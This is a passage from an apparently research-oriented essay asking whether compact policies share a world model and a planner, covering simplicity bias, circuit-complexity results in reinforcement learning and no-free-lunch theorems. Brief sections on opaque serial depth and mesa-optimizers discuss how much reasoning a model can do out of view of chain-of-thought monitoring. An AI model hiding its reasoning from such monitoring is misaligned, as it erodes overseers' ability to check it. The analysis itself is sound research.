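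For networks without loops, the relevant result may be one that Musat attributes to Jacot (2025). It concerns ResNets (feedforward networks with shortcuts between layers), where the minimum norm roughly follows the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the function. A circuit has to include every repetition of a loop separately, so a short program with a long-running loop can still need large total weights. If both results carry over to practice, small weights favour short programs in looped networks and small amounts of computation in feedforward ones. Vendrov's distinction between small norm and short description would then be correct for the networks he had in mind.

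### Volume and flat minima

Vendrov also gave a counterexample to Wentworth's argument from parameter-space volume. Suppose a model is a single N-by-N grid of parameters that transforms one list of numbers into another. In general, its behaviour has no shorter description than the grid itself. Some simpler behaviours, such as those that lose part of the input, fill more of the parameter space. But a random grid almost certainly keeps all of the input, so the preference for simple behaviour has practically no effect. The volume argument therefore needs further assumptions about the network.

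Bushnaq's defence was that networks that compute fewer independent features have flatter minima, regions of parameter space where the error stays low as the parameters change. He expected a penalty on large weights to reduce the information passing between parts of the network, and with it the number of features. He recalled experiments by his group in which a penalty on connections had widened these regions, but he wasn't sure anyone had tested this with the L2 norm as the penalty.

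Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, worked out part of the theory. He considers a learner that starts with equal weight on all parameter settings within some range and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Its total error over N predictions, in bits, is at most

C + Nε + the total error of any one chosen setting.

Here C is −log₂ of the fraction of parameter space whose predictions match those of the chosen parameters to within ε. If a good predictor takes up 2^−2000 of the space, C is 2,000 bits. Spread over 100,000 predictions, that adds only 0.02 bits to each. A predictor that takes up a large volume is therefore easy to learn, even when later data are of a different kind from the training data.

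The compression argument also depends on short programs occupying large volumes of parameter space, which Bushnaq has not proved. He thinks it is probably false for arbitrary networks, because some kinds cannot imitate a general-purpose computer. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can, but the proof for them was harder than he expected, because the parameters a program does not use must not interfere with it, whatever values they take. In his constructions so far, preventing interference means that each bit of program takes up more than one bit of parameter space.

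Even a complete proof would not fully answer Vendrov's objection. The programs in Bushnaq's comparison have limits on time and memory, so the theory would show that learning favours short programs among those fast enough to run. In the maze, with ten steps per move, learning would still favour the signposts.

This idealised learner may also not describe gradient descent well. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* argues that the two are usually completely different learning algorithms, because gradient descent moves through parameter space in small local steps. Pakman and colleagues' results with small classifiers support this doubt when data are scarce. But Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found that, for simple Boolean functions, gradient descent arrived at much the same functions as random sampling would predict.

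### What the measured bias shows

Networks with random parameters mostly produce simple functions. In 2018, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* also reported that trained networks make more errors when the target function is complex. These results did not establish that the bias towards simple functions makes trained networks generalise well, because it was hard to change the bias and measure the effect.

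Mingard and colleagues found that drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the preference for simple functions in networks with the tanh activation function. They trained ten-layer networks on functions of seven bits, using 64 of the 128 possible inputs for training and the rest for testing. Networks with a narrow range and networks with a range eight times as wide both fitted the training data perfectly. The networks with the wide range did significantly worse on the test inputs when the target function was simple, and both kinds did poorly when it was very complex.

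The researchers estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. However, the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex functions can still be more likely in total. To be useful, a bias has to halve a function's probability for roughly every extra bit, and the networks with the narrow range came close to this.

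That is strong evidence that networks are biased towards simple functions and that the bias matters. It does not show whether the bias is towards functions that are short to describe or quick to compute, because functions with repetitive outputs are usually both. Testing Vendrov's claim would require target functions that are simple in one sense but not the other, such as an irregular-looking function that a short program can produce only after thousands of steps. If Jacot's result is a good guide, such a function would count as complex for an ordinary feedforward network.

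### Models that reason before answering

Vendrov wrote about networks that give an answer after a fixed number of steps. Many language models now write a chain of thought, intermediate steps in text, before they answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the model runs again on the text so far. This affects both of the constraints discussed above. The number of steps per answer is no longer fixed, and a loop over tokens needs only one copy of its body because every repetition uses the same weights.

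*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much sequential computation fits between tokens. It counts the longest chain of dependent operations, because independent operations can run in parallel. Adding up n numbers, for instance, takes about log₂ n steps, because pairs can be added at the same time. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, the paper reports an upper limit of 11,662 steps per token. This is a finer count than Vendrov's 50 steps, each of which could contain a whole layer. By the same count, a chain of 10,000 tokens allows up to about 117 million steps.

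Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think that the limit on computation per token restricts planning. An ordinary computer can plan in a reasonable amount of time in a Markov decision process, where each action leads to new states with certain probabilities. Under widely believed conjectures, however, no low-depth circuit can do this in general. They infer that a network of limited depth would have difficulty doing much planning in one pass. Mazes are easier in this respect, since the grid method needs few rounds even when the maze is large. The result therefore supports Vendrov for a single pass and for problems that are hard to parallelise, but a long chain of thought removes the depth obstacle.

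Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a system that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to compute, which makes mesa-optimizers more likely. By 2026, AI systems could spend a very large amount of computation on one problem. Sunehag cites OpenAI's report that about 10,000 agents used roughly 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours, or about 13 million tokens per agent, to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

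The limit within a single pass has changed much less. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that among models with published weights, the depth between tokens has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. So most of the additional sequential computation has come from writing more tokens. If these models have learned to search, much of the search may happen in the text, with the network carrying out one step at a time.

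Some newer designs repeat computation without producing ordinary text after each pass. DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts a block of text and revises it several times. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's depth at up to 608,016 steps, 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, if its intermediate states count as unreadable. If they count as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1. The steps are available for planning in either case, though the difference matters for monitoring the model's reasoning.

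Long reasoning makes search feasible, but it still takes time and money. Sheffield and colleagues mention that developers may penalise the length of the chain of thought in later training. This would penalise running time, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour heuristics. Sunehag describes how training on written reasoning can also change a model's weights, so that it may learn a method that reduces its work on later tasks. A model that has often reached the same kind of answer by a long search might then learn to give it directly.

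## The case that the world model is shared more than the planner

Limits on computation discourage planning, but they don't discourage storing facts about the environment. Those facts may also account for most of the space a policy saves by reusing its parts, because a general planning method can fit on a page, while a description of one city's streets, shops and timetables fills a book.

Suppose a planner takes 10,000 bits, a world model takes 1,000,000 bits, and a policy has to achieve 100 goals in one environment. These sizes are illustrative, and the totals below leave out the bits needed to specify the goals and connect the components.

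| Design | Bits for planners | Bits for models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 101,000,000 |
| Only the planner shared | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,010,000 |
| Only the model shared | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Both shared | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 |

Sharing a part removes 99 copies of it, so the saving is proportional to the part's size. Sharing the 10,000-bit planner saves 990,000 bits, while sharing the 1,000,000-bit world model saves 99,000,000.

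Once the policy shares the model, the 100 copies of the planner take up half of the remaining space, so sharing the planner too cuts the policy to about half its length. If training favours short policies at all, this saving of 990,000 bits strongly favours sharing the planner. The table supports the claim that most of the saving comes from sharing the model, but it gives no reason to expect a separate planner for each goal.

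Which part is larger depends on the environment. In the 20-by-20 maze, the map takes 760 bits and the route-finder takes 2,000. The route-finder stays the same length in a bigger maze, while the map grows with the number of squares. The map is longer than the route-finder in mazes at least 33 squares wide, and it takes 79,600 bits in a maze 200 squares wide.

### Policies shorter than the model

The table also assumes that a separate policy for one goal would contain a whole planner and a whole model. That is only an upper limit. For any environment with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps,

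K(policy) ≤ K(model) + K(goal) + c,

where c is the length of a planner that works out the best action from any model and goal, together with the glue. The inequality holds because a program made of these parts computes the policy, but a much shorter program may compute it too. Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, gives the example of a policy that always takes the same action. One line describes it, however complicated the environment is.

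If a direct policy for each goal takes 5,000 bits, 100 policies take 500,000 bits, half the length of the world model alone. If naming each goal takes 100 bits, the design that shares the world model and the planner is shorter than the direct policies only when there are at least 207 goals.

A model can also contain many facts that no goal depends on. Dong, Luo and Ma (2020) point out in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that part of a state can be arbitrarily hard to predict while the reward depends only on the rest. If a film were playing on the walls of a maze, predicting the next picture would take many bits, but none of them would help a walker find the exit. A compact policy would leave the film out, so the 1,000,000 bits in the table should include only facts that bear on the goals. A wider range of goals makes more facts relevant, and the theorems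 showing that a model can be recovered from behaviour depend on such a range.

### Environments described in the input

Sharing the planner saves more than sharing the world model if every task has its own environment and the policy receives a description of it. A policy that gets a drawing of a new maze each time has no map to store. Across 100 such mazes, sharing the planner still saves 990,000 bits, while sharing stored maps saves nothing. FF works this way, since it reads the facts and actions of each problem from its input. A policy for the randomised mazes that Vendrov treats as an exception would too.

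Such a policy still needs to know how to use the description. In every drawing, a line stands for a wall and a wall stops the walker. This rule is a small world model because it predicts the results of moves, and the policy can reuse it in every maze. Most environments combine general rules like this with their own details. A courier gains most from remembering streets if they always work in one city, but from being good at planning routes if they get a new city and a street map every day.

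### Simple dynamics and complicated policies

So far the sizes of the parts have been assumptions. Several researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, have compared models and policies mathematically. In their work, a model consists of the dynamics, which give the next state for each state and action, and the reward function, which serves as the goal.

Dong and colleagues built an environment whose state is a number between 0 and 1. There are two actions. Action 0 doubles the number and drops any whole part, which in binary deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2^−H, where H is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The reward at each step is about 1 if the first binary digit is 1, and about 0 otherwise.

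With H = 4, action 0 takes the state 0.10110 to 0.0110, and action 1 takes it to 0.0111. The extra 1 reaches the front after three more moves and earns a reward. The best policy is therefore to take action 1 if digit H + 1 is 0.

A graph of the dynamics has at most three straight pieces for each action. A graph of the optimal policy jumps every time digit H + 1 changes, so it has 2^(H+1) pieces, or about two million when H is 20. Dong and colleagues prove that a policy made of straight pieces needs exponentially many to earn even 92% of the best possible reward, so a network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide.

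But a policy with many pieces can still have a short description. "Check digit H + 1" is a heuristic, and as a program it is about as short as the dynamics. The theorem shows that shallow networks represent this policy inefficiently. Deeper networks can do better because each layer can multiply the number of pieces. Dong and colleagues tried a deep network that repeats a planning step in each of H layers, but it was hard to train even on a toy problem.

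Planning at run time reduces what the network has to store. If the policy looks k steps ahead and then uses a stored estimate of the remaining reward, an estimate with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is enough. Each extra step of lookahead halves the number of pieces, but it doubles the running time if the planner tries every sequence of actions.

The researchers also generated 1,000 random environments with at most four pieces in the dynamics for each action and a planning horizon of ten steps. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When the researchers used a less random method designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of the environments. In one environment with a 765-piece policy, a network with 16,384 hidden units did not come close to the best reward after a million training runs. Adding three steps of planning with learned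 dynamics brought the reward close to the best.

Dong and colleagues did not find the same gap in realistic tasks, which included controlling a simulated humanoid, turning a cube with a robot hand, and robot-arm tasks such as pushing and placing objects. With enough experience, ordinary networks could represent policies that matched the best known performance. Planning helped the systems learn from less experience but did not improve the final result. Policies too complicated for a network are easy to construct, but these results give no evidence that they are common in practice.

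### Predicting success and choosing actions

*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) replaces the count of straight pieces with a more general measure, the size of a Boolean circuit with a fixed depth. In its simplest example, the state is a row of n bits, an action flips any two of them, and the reward comes when every bit is 0. A shallow circuit can compute the dynamics, because whether a bit flips depends only on whether the action names it.

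The agent can reach the reward only if the number of 1s is even. A fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates must grow exponentially with n to check this, so it cannot efficiently compute the value function, which gives the total future reward available from each state.

The policy is much easier, because it can repeatedly flip the first and last 1 in the row without computing whether the number of 1s is even. The policy is also easier in the larger class of environments that Zhu and colleagues study. In the basic version, a pointer moves along a row of bits, and at each step the agent either flips the bit under the pointer or moves on. The agent gets a reward when the row matches a target and the pointer has reached its last position. Computing the value requires counting the bits that are still wrong, but choosing an action requires checking only one. These theorems therefore establish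 a gap between the model and the value function, but not between the model and the policy.

Even this gap is modest for neural networks. Feng and Zhong (2023) note in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* that a network with a fixed number of layers can do the counting without growing exponentially. They then use the 3-SAT problem to construct environments in which choosing the action is itself hard.

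A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "A or B or not C". The problem is to decide whether some way of setting the variables to true or false makes every clause true. Checking one setting is quick, but deciding whether any setting works is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

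In Feng and Zhong's formula game, the state contains a formula, the current values of its n variables and a step counter. On the first move, the player either gives up for a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or plays on. A player who plays on sets the variables one at a time and gets a reward of 1 if the final values make the formula true, and 0 otherwise.

A shallow circuit can compute the rules of this game. Each move copies the formula, changes at most one variable and updates the counter, and the circuit can check all the clauses in parallel to compute the reward. But playing on is the best first move if and only if the formula has a solution, so choosing the first move correctly requires solving 3-SAT. Under a widely believed conjecture, no network with a fixed number of layers can do this for every formula unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in n. The formula is part of the state,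 so the policy does not have to store it. The policy can reuse the rules of the game and a method for finding solutions from one formula to the next.

Feng and Zhong also designed a circuit game with an easy policy. The state contains a Boolean circuit and a list of its gates' values, all unknown at first. On each move the player picks a gate, and the environment fills in its value if the values of its inputs are already known. The player receives a reward when the last gate has the value 1. The player only has to work through the gates in a suitable order, and Feng and Zhong prove that a shallow circuit can represent the best policy.

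Predicting whether the reward will come is much harder because it requires evaluating the whole circuit, which is a P-complete problem. A computer can solve it in polynomial time, but most researchers believe that doing many operations in parallel cannot make it fast, which would put it out of reach of shallow networks. The player does not need to evaluate the circuit because the environment does so one gate at a time, so even a player who does not know what an AND gate computes can reach the reward. The formula game and the circuit game both have simple dynamics, but only the formula game requires difficult planning, so we cannot tell from a simple model alone whether a good policy needs a planner.

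Feng and Zhong propose that the model is generally the easiest to represent, then the policy, then the value function. As long as there are not too many actions, the policy is never much harder to represent than the value function, because a simple circuit can find the best action by comparing the actions' values. The claim that the model is easier to represent than the policy is less secure. Feng and Zhong acknowledge that it fails when the dynamics are complicated and the reward is always zero, though they consider such cases untypical. The maze with a film on its walls is a less extreme exception, and environments full of irrelevant detail do not seem unusual.

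Their experiments with four simulated robots gave the order they expected. They trained networks of several sizes to imitate each function and found the largest errors for the value function, followed by the policy. Zhu and colleagues had compared only the model and the value function, in five simulated robots, and also found the value function harder. However, the comparison may make the dynamics look easier to imitate than they are. A simulated robot hardly moves in one short time step, so a network that copied the current state would probably predict much of the next one.

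### Short programs and large circuits

The formula game is consistent with the inequality K(policy) ≤ K(model) + K(goal) + c. Its rules are short, so its best policy must also have a short description, such as: "Try every setting of the variables, and play on if one of them works." With 100 variables, this program may have to check 2^100 settings, or about 10^30. The program is short but can take a very long time to run, and a circuit that follows it has to include all of those checks.

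NP-completeness alone does not prove that the circuit must be large. Liberatore explains that the difficulty of finding an answer implies nothing about the answer's length. For example, whether a program halts is a single bit, yet no general method can find it. Similarly, an enormous computation done in advance might produce a small circuit that plays the formula game perfectly for formulas of one fixed length.

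Liberatore gives an example of an environment with ten coins and ten actions that each toss one coin. A table of all its transition probabilities has about ten million entries, but one sentence describes the whole system. He proves that some environments with such short descriptions have no small circuit for their best policies, because the size of the circuit has to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the description. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes of problems, keeps getting harder without end, as most researchers believe.

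Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002), in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, had already proved a similar result that covers policies earning well below the best possible reward. They describe the difficulty as "representational rather than just computational".

In environments like these, a system cannot store a ready-made circuit for each goal, but it can easily store the model, which is a good reason to reuse the model. However, a stored model does not choose actions, so the system also needs a planner, and one planner will do for every goal. The theorems therefore support reusing both parts. They do not show that the model matters more, and that claim depends on the relative sizes of the two.

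The planner also needs enough time to run. In the formula game, a network with a fixed number of layers would have to spread the computation over many passes or get a lower reward.

### Heuristics as part of the planner or the model

Practical planners depend on heuristics, and in Corrêa and colleagues' experiment, heuristics written for a single domain usually worked best. An efficient planner may therefore be much longer than 10,000 bits.

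Suppose the planner uses 500,000 bits of heuristics that work only in this environment. If the heuristics count as part of the planner, the planner takes 510,000 bits, and sharing it across 100 goals saves about 50 million bits, half as much as sharing the model saves. If they count as part of the model, sharing the planner saves only 990,000 bits, as before.

There is a good case for counting heuristics that work for many goals as part of the world model. Wentworth suggests that they work partly because distant parts of the world affect one another through only a few summary quantities, while noise wipes out other information. For example, a shop's prices and opening hours affect its customers, but the arrangement of its stockroom usually does not, so a planner can concentrate on the first two for many different errands. This heuristic rests on a fact about the environment, as does the advice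 to head for the only gap between two halves of a maze.

One way to decide whether heuristics belong with the planner or the world model is to move the policy to a new environment and see what it has to replace. In a new maze, the map and the advice about the gap both become useless, while the route-finder still works. By this test, the heuristics belong with the model, and the planner remains small. But the test also makes the claim that most of the shared information is in the model partly true by definition, because anything specific to the environment counts as part of the model.

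Another way to decide whether a part belongs to the planner or the world model is by what it does. A world model predicts the results of actions, while a heuristic narrows down which actions to consider. By this test, the heuristics belong to the planner, which is then large and reusable across goals but mostly useless in other environments. The choice of test doesn't change the length of the policy or of the portion that carries over to a new environment.

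A policy can generate some of its heuristics instead of storing them, as the planner FF does. But when it has to act quickly, it may need to store more of them, and they can take more bits than the world model. The signposts for the 20-by-20 maze take 34,400 bits, about 45 times as many as the map.

The signposts also show that a policy can reuse a world model without having a planner. A square's signpost for reaching a neighbouring square points straight at it exactly when there is an opening between the two, so anyone could reconstruct the whole map from the signposts. The policy uses the same signposts for all 400 exits, but it only looks up one move at a time.

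## The case that nothing need be shared without assumptions about the environments

Maps, route-finders and signposts save space because the tasks have something in common. The 400 exits are all in one maze, and even when every task has a new maze, a line in the drawing always stands for a wall. But environments could follow completely unrelated rules, and then a policy could not reuse anything from one environment in another. This objection draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that all methods do equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally.

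David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorem for learning in 1996. A learner sees the correct yes-or-no labels for some inputs and has to predict the rest. Averaged over all possible ways to label the inputs, every learner gets half of the unseen labels right, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready published a version for optimisation, in which a searcher tries to find the highest value of an unknown function by checking one point at a time. Averaged over all functions, no searcher does better than one that picks points at random, provided neither checks the same point twice.

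### Eight functions on three points

The smallest interesting case has three points, A, B and C, each with a value of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. A fixed searcher always looks at A, then B, then C. An adaptive searcher starts with B, then goes to A if it found a 1 and to C if it found a 0.

| Values at A, B, C | Fixed searcher finds | Adaptive searcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
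| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |

Both searchers find the same eight sequences, though for different functions. Each finds a 1 on the first query for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one.

There are twelve possible searchers, and the same is true of each, because we can always work out the function from the sequence of results. We know where the searcher starts, so the first result gives us the value at that point. It also determines where the searcher goes next, so the second result gives us another value, and so on. Each sequence therefore comes from exactly one function, so any score that depends only on the results has the same average for all twelve searchers. The same proof works for any finite number of points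 and values.

The theorem for learning is just as short. If a learner has seen a 1 at A and a 1 at B, two functions still fit, and they disagree about C. Either guess about C is right for one function and wrong for the other. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, show that if all functions are weighted equally and there are m possible labels, every learner gets a fraction (m − 1)/m of the unseen labels wrong on average, whatever the training data. They also point out that equal weighting is a strange assumption, because under it a thousand years of blue skies would leave the sky just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

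Another version, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, needs no averaging. For every learner there is a task that it will probably do badly on but that another learner gets entirely right. This holds in any world, but it doesn't show how often such tasks occur.

### Closure under permutation

In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that the optimisation theorem holds for a smaller class of functions, weighted equally, if and only if the class is closed under permutation. This means that rearranging the values of any function in the class among the points always gives another function in the class. When the theorem holds, all searchers do equally well on average, by every measure of performance.

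The three functions with a single 1 form a closed class. If we remove the function that has its 1 at A, the remaining two don't. A searcher that tries B and then C now needs 1.5 queries on average to find the 1, while one that tries A and then B needs 2.5.

Closed classes are rare because each must contain either all or none of the functions with a given number of 1s. With three points, 15 of the 255 non-empty classes are closed. With ten points, only about 2,000 of the 2^1,024 classes are closed. Igel and Toussaint (2001) proved in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that, in general, the share of closed classes becomes negligible as the number of points grows. They also argued that practical problems are unlikely to form a closed class.

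The class of functions that give each square's distance from the exit of a maze isn't closed under shuffling of the values. The squares at distance 1 are always next to the exit, and shuffling would usually put those values somewhere else. A searcher that has found a square at distance 1 can therefore look for the exit in the adjacent squares.

However, if a class isn't closed, we know only that some searchers do better than others by at least one measure of performance. The difference may be small, and there may be none by the measure we care about.

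### Environments made of coin flips

The same reasoning gives an objection to the compression argument. Suppose an environment has k situations, and a separate coin flip has fixed whether the right action in each one is left or right. The best policy is then a string of k random bits. Few strings have short programs, so describing this policy almost certainly takes about k bits. A second environment with its own coin flips requires about k more. The two policies have practically no algorithmic mutual information, meaning that describing them together saves almost no bits.

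We could still build a planner for these environments. The world model would record which action pays off in each situation, and the planner would compare the two payoffs and pick the higher one. This system would always act correctly, but its model would contain all the coin flips, just as the lookup table does, and the planner would only add to the length. If we treat each new set of flips as a new goal, each goal is as long as its policy, so the shared design never becomes shorter than separate policies, however many goals there are.

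But a compact policy can't do well when the correct actions are random. Goldblum and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no classifier much shorter than a list of random labels can predict those labels much better than chance. Suppose a policy of one million bits chooses between two actions in each of 100 million situations, and the correct action in each was picked at random. Their bound implies that the policy can be right in at most about 56% of them.

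This weakens the objection, because coin-flip environments allow no small, successful policies and so can't provide an example of one without shared parts. If a policy of one million bits did choose correctly in nearly all of the 100 million situations, the correct actions would have to follow some pattern. A small policy's success therefore implies part of the compression argument's premise about environments. It doesn't show what kind of pattern the actions follow, and many patterns have nothing to do with planning.

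### The theorems in arguments about general intelligence

Several researchers have used no-free-lunch reasoning against the idea of general intelligence. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist, because no problem-solving method can beat chance across all possible problems. He considered human intelligence to be specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus.

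Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He agreed that no method beats chance across all possible worlds, but argued that some methods are still much more general than others in worlds like ours. His example is predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%, while Laplace's rule of succession gives it a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. The fixed rule is best for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but Laplace's rule soon does nearly as well on that coin and can also learn any other bias.

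In this example, the more general rule loses only a few bits if the coin is fair and saves far more if it is biased. We can measure a rule by the number of bits needed to record the flips using its predictions. If we assume a fair coin, 1,000 flips always take 1,000 bits. Laplace's rule needs about 1,005 bits if exactly 500 of the flips are heads, which is five more, and about 846 if 730 are heads, which is 154 fewer.

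Yudkowsky gives other examples of more general methods. A person can spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule only learns that a third of the flips are heads. People can also work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because the same physical laws hold there. He makes a good case that one learning method can serve many environments. But spotting patterns in coin flips doesn't require a planner, so his reply doesn't show that general systems contain one.

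The dispute resumed in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. But he thinks brains and AI foundation models are general because their architectures could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

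LeCun has also supported his view with a counting argument. If the eye sends the brain a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into two classes. The visual system can compute only a tiny fraction of these. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that AI should aim to learn important tasks to a superhuman level instead of pursuing generality.

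The count is correct, but it applies to every finite system. At most 2^b policies fit in b bits, which is a tiny share of all possible policies. The count doesn't measure how many of the tasks that actually arise such a policy can do. Hassabis's reply is of limited use here because he assumes enough memory, and the compression argument is about systems that don't have enough.

LeCun also thinks intelligence consists of predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. So one can reject the idea of general intelligence and still expect capable systems to contain a world model and a planner.

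### Giving simple problems more weight

One reply to the theorems is to replace equal weights with more plausible ones. We could flip coins to choose a program and let it produce the correct answers, rather than flip coins to choose the answers directly. This gives Ray Solomonoff's universal distribution, in which a function's probability is roughly 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), defend this weighting because it assumes some structure without specifying what kind.

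Lattimore and Hutter prove that under this distribution, some learner gets fewer than half of the unseen yes-or-no labels wrong on average, if there are enough inputs and it has seen all but a fixed number of them. When every label it has seen is 1, this learner predicts 1 for the rest. The function that is 1 everywhere has such a short program that its probability stays above a fixed level as the number of inputs grows, while any other function that fits the data becomes less and less likely. When the learner has seen any other label, it can make a constant guess that is right at least half the time. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", since the learner may beat chance by almost nothing.

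Their main theorem gives a stronger guarantee for a learner that picks the simplest function that fits the training data. If the true function has complexity K and the learner sees a small random fraction θ of the n inputs, its error rate on the rest is at most roughly 2K/(nθ). For a 500-bit function and a million inputs, with 1% of them used for training, that is about 10%. The full bound also contains constants, which Lattimore and Hutter put at 100 to 500 bits each.

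Even a simple problem needs good training data. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, and the correct label is the first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will probably conclude that the label is always 0 and mislabel all eight strings starting with 1. If we instead choose the strings it sees by coin flips, it will very likely find the right rule.

The learner in this theorem is uncomputable because it has to compare Kolmogorov complexities. Shane Legg has proved that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself, so a small one can't be fully general. Still, the theorem gives defenders of a shared world model the single method they need, one that can learn any environment with enough structure.

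Choosing actions is harder than predicting labels, and simplicity helps less with it. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) proves that, under that distribution, some search methods find a function's highest value sooner on average than others whenever there are enough points. For example, a function might be 1 at one of about a million points and 0 at the rest. If the 1 is at the first point, a fixed short program describes the function. If it is at a typical point, the program also needs about 20 bits for the position, which makes the function far less likely, so it helps to try points with simple positions first.

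They also prove that the average number of queries still grows in proportion to the number of points for any searcher. If the searcher is computable, a short program can simulate it on every possible function and print one whose highest value the searcher finds only at the last point. This program is only slightly longer than the searcher, so such a function keeps at least a fixed probability as the number of points grows.

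That probability may be tiny. For a 100-bit searcher, it is on the order of 2^−100, so even with 2^120 points the proof guarantees an average of only about a million queries. Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating the result.

Their most useful observation is that needle-in-a-haystack functions, which have a single 1 and are 0 everywhere else, are short to describe but hard to search. With a million points, such a function takes about 20 bits plus a constant to describe, whereas a random function with values of 0 and 1 takes about a million bits. Yet if the 1 is equally likely to be at any point, every searcher needs about half a million queries on average to find it. The same is true of a safe with a 20-bit combination. A policy should store the combination if it never changes, but if it changes and leaves no clues, a planner makes no difference.

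These results assume that a searcher learns about a function only by looking up its values. They therefore don't limit a planner such as FF, which can do better because it reads a description of the environment. The theorems do show that a simple environment isn't necessarily easy to search.

### Evidence from real data

Whether real problems have the structure these replies assume is partly an empirical question. Goldblum and colleagues tested it by using trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 yes-or-no labels, and a classifier assigns 90% probability to the correct label each time. Encoding the labels with the classifier takes about 1,500 bits. If describing the classifier takes another 2,000 bits, the total is 3,500 bits instead of 10,000. Fewer than one in 2^6,400 random lists of labels could be compressed that much.

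The researchers did this for a range of tabular datasets and two image collections. They compressed the labels of most of the tabular datasets and both image collections to well below the length of a plain list, so real labels are far from random.

They also found that a network designed for one kind of data can work on another. They converted tables on topics such as airline delays and ad clicks into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained a small image network on them. The tables had no spatial structure, but the network still predicted new cases well. Bounds based on simplicity alone explained most of its performance.

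In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 sequences of numbers produced by short arithmetic formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. GPT-2 networks with random parameters also assigned higher probability to simple sequences, though here simplicity was measured only by how soon the sequence repeated.

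The GPT-3 result goes further than the earlier experiments on repetition, because squares and products don't repeat. But the formulas were short and quick to calculate, and GPT-3 had presumably been trained on text that included many such sequences. So the result isn't evidence that networks prefer short programs that take a long time to run, as planners often do. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers do limited computation per input and so can't carry out many simple algorithms that would generalise well.

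They also argue that choosing the right specialist for a problem can take relatively little data. Suppose someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples and keeps the best. With a probability above 99%, its error on new data will be less than 3.4 percentage points above its error in the test. This counts against the idea that every problem needs an expert to choose the method. But it also means that a system could perform well on many problems by picking among specialists that have no parts in common. The case for shared parts therefore still depends on the size limit, since such a collection is ruled out only if it takes too much space.

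### What a disproof would have to assume

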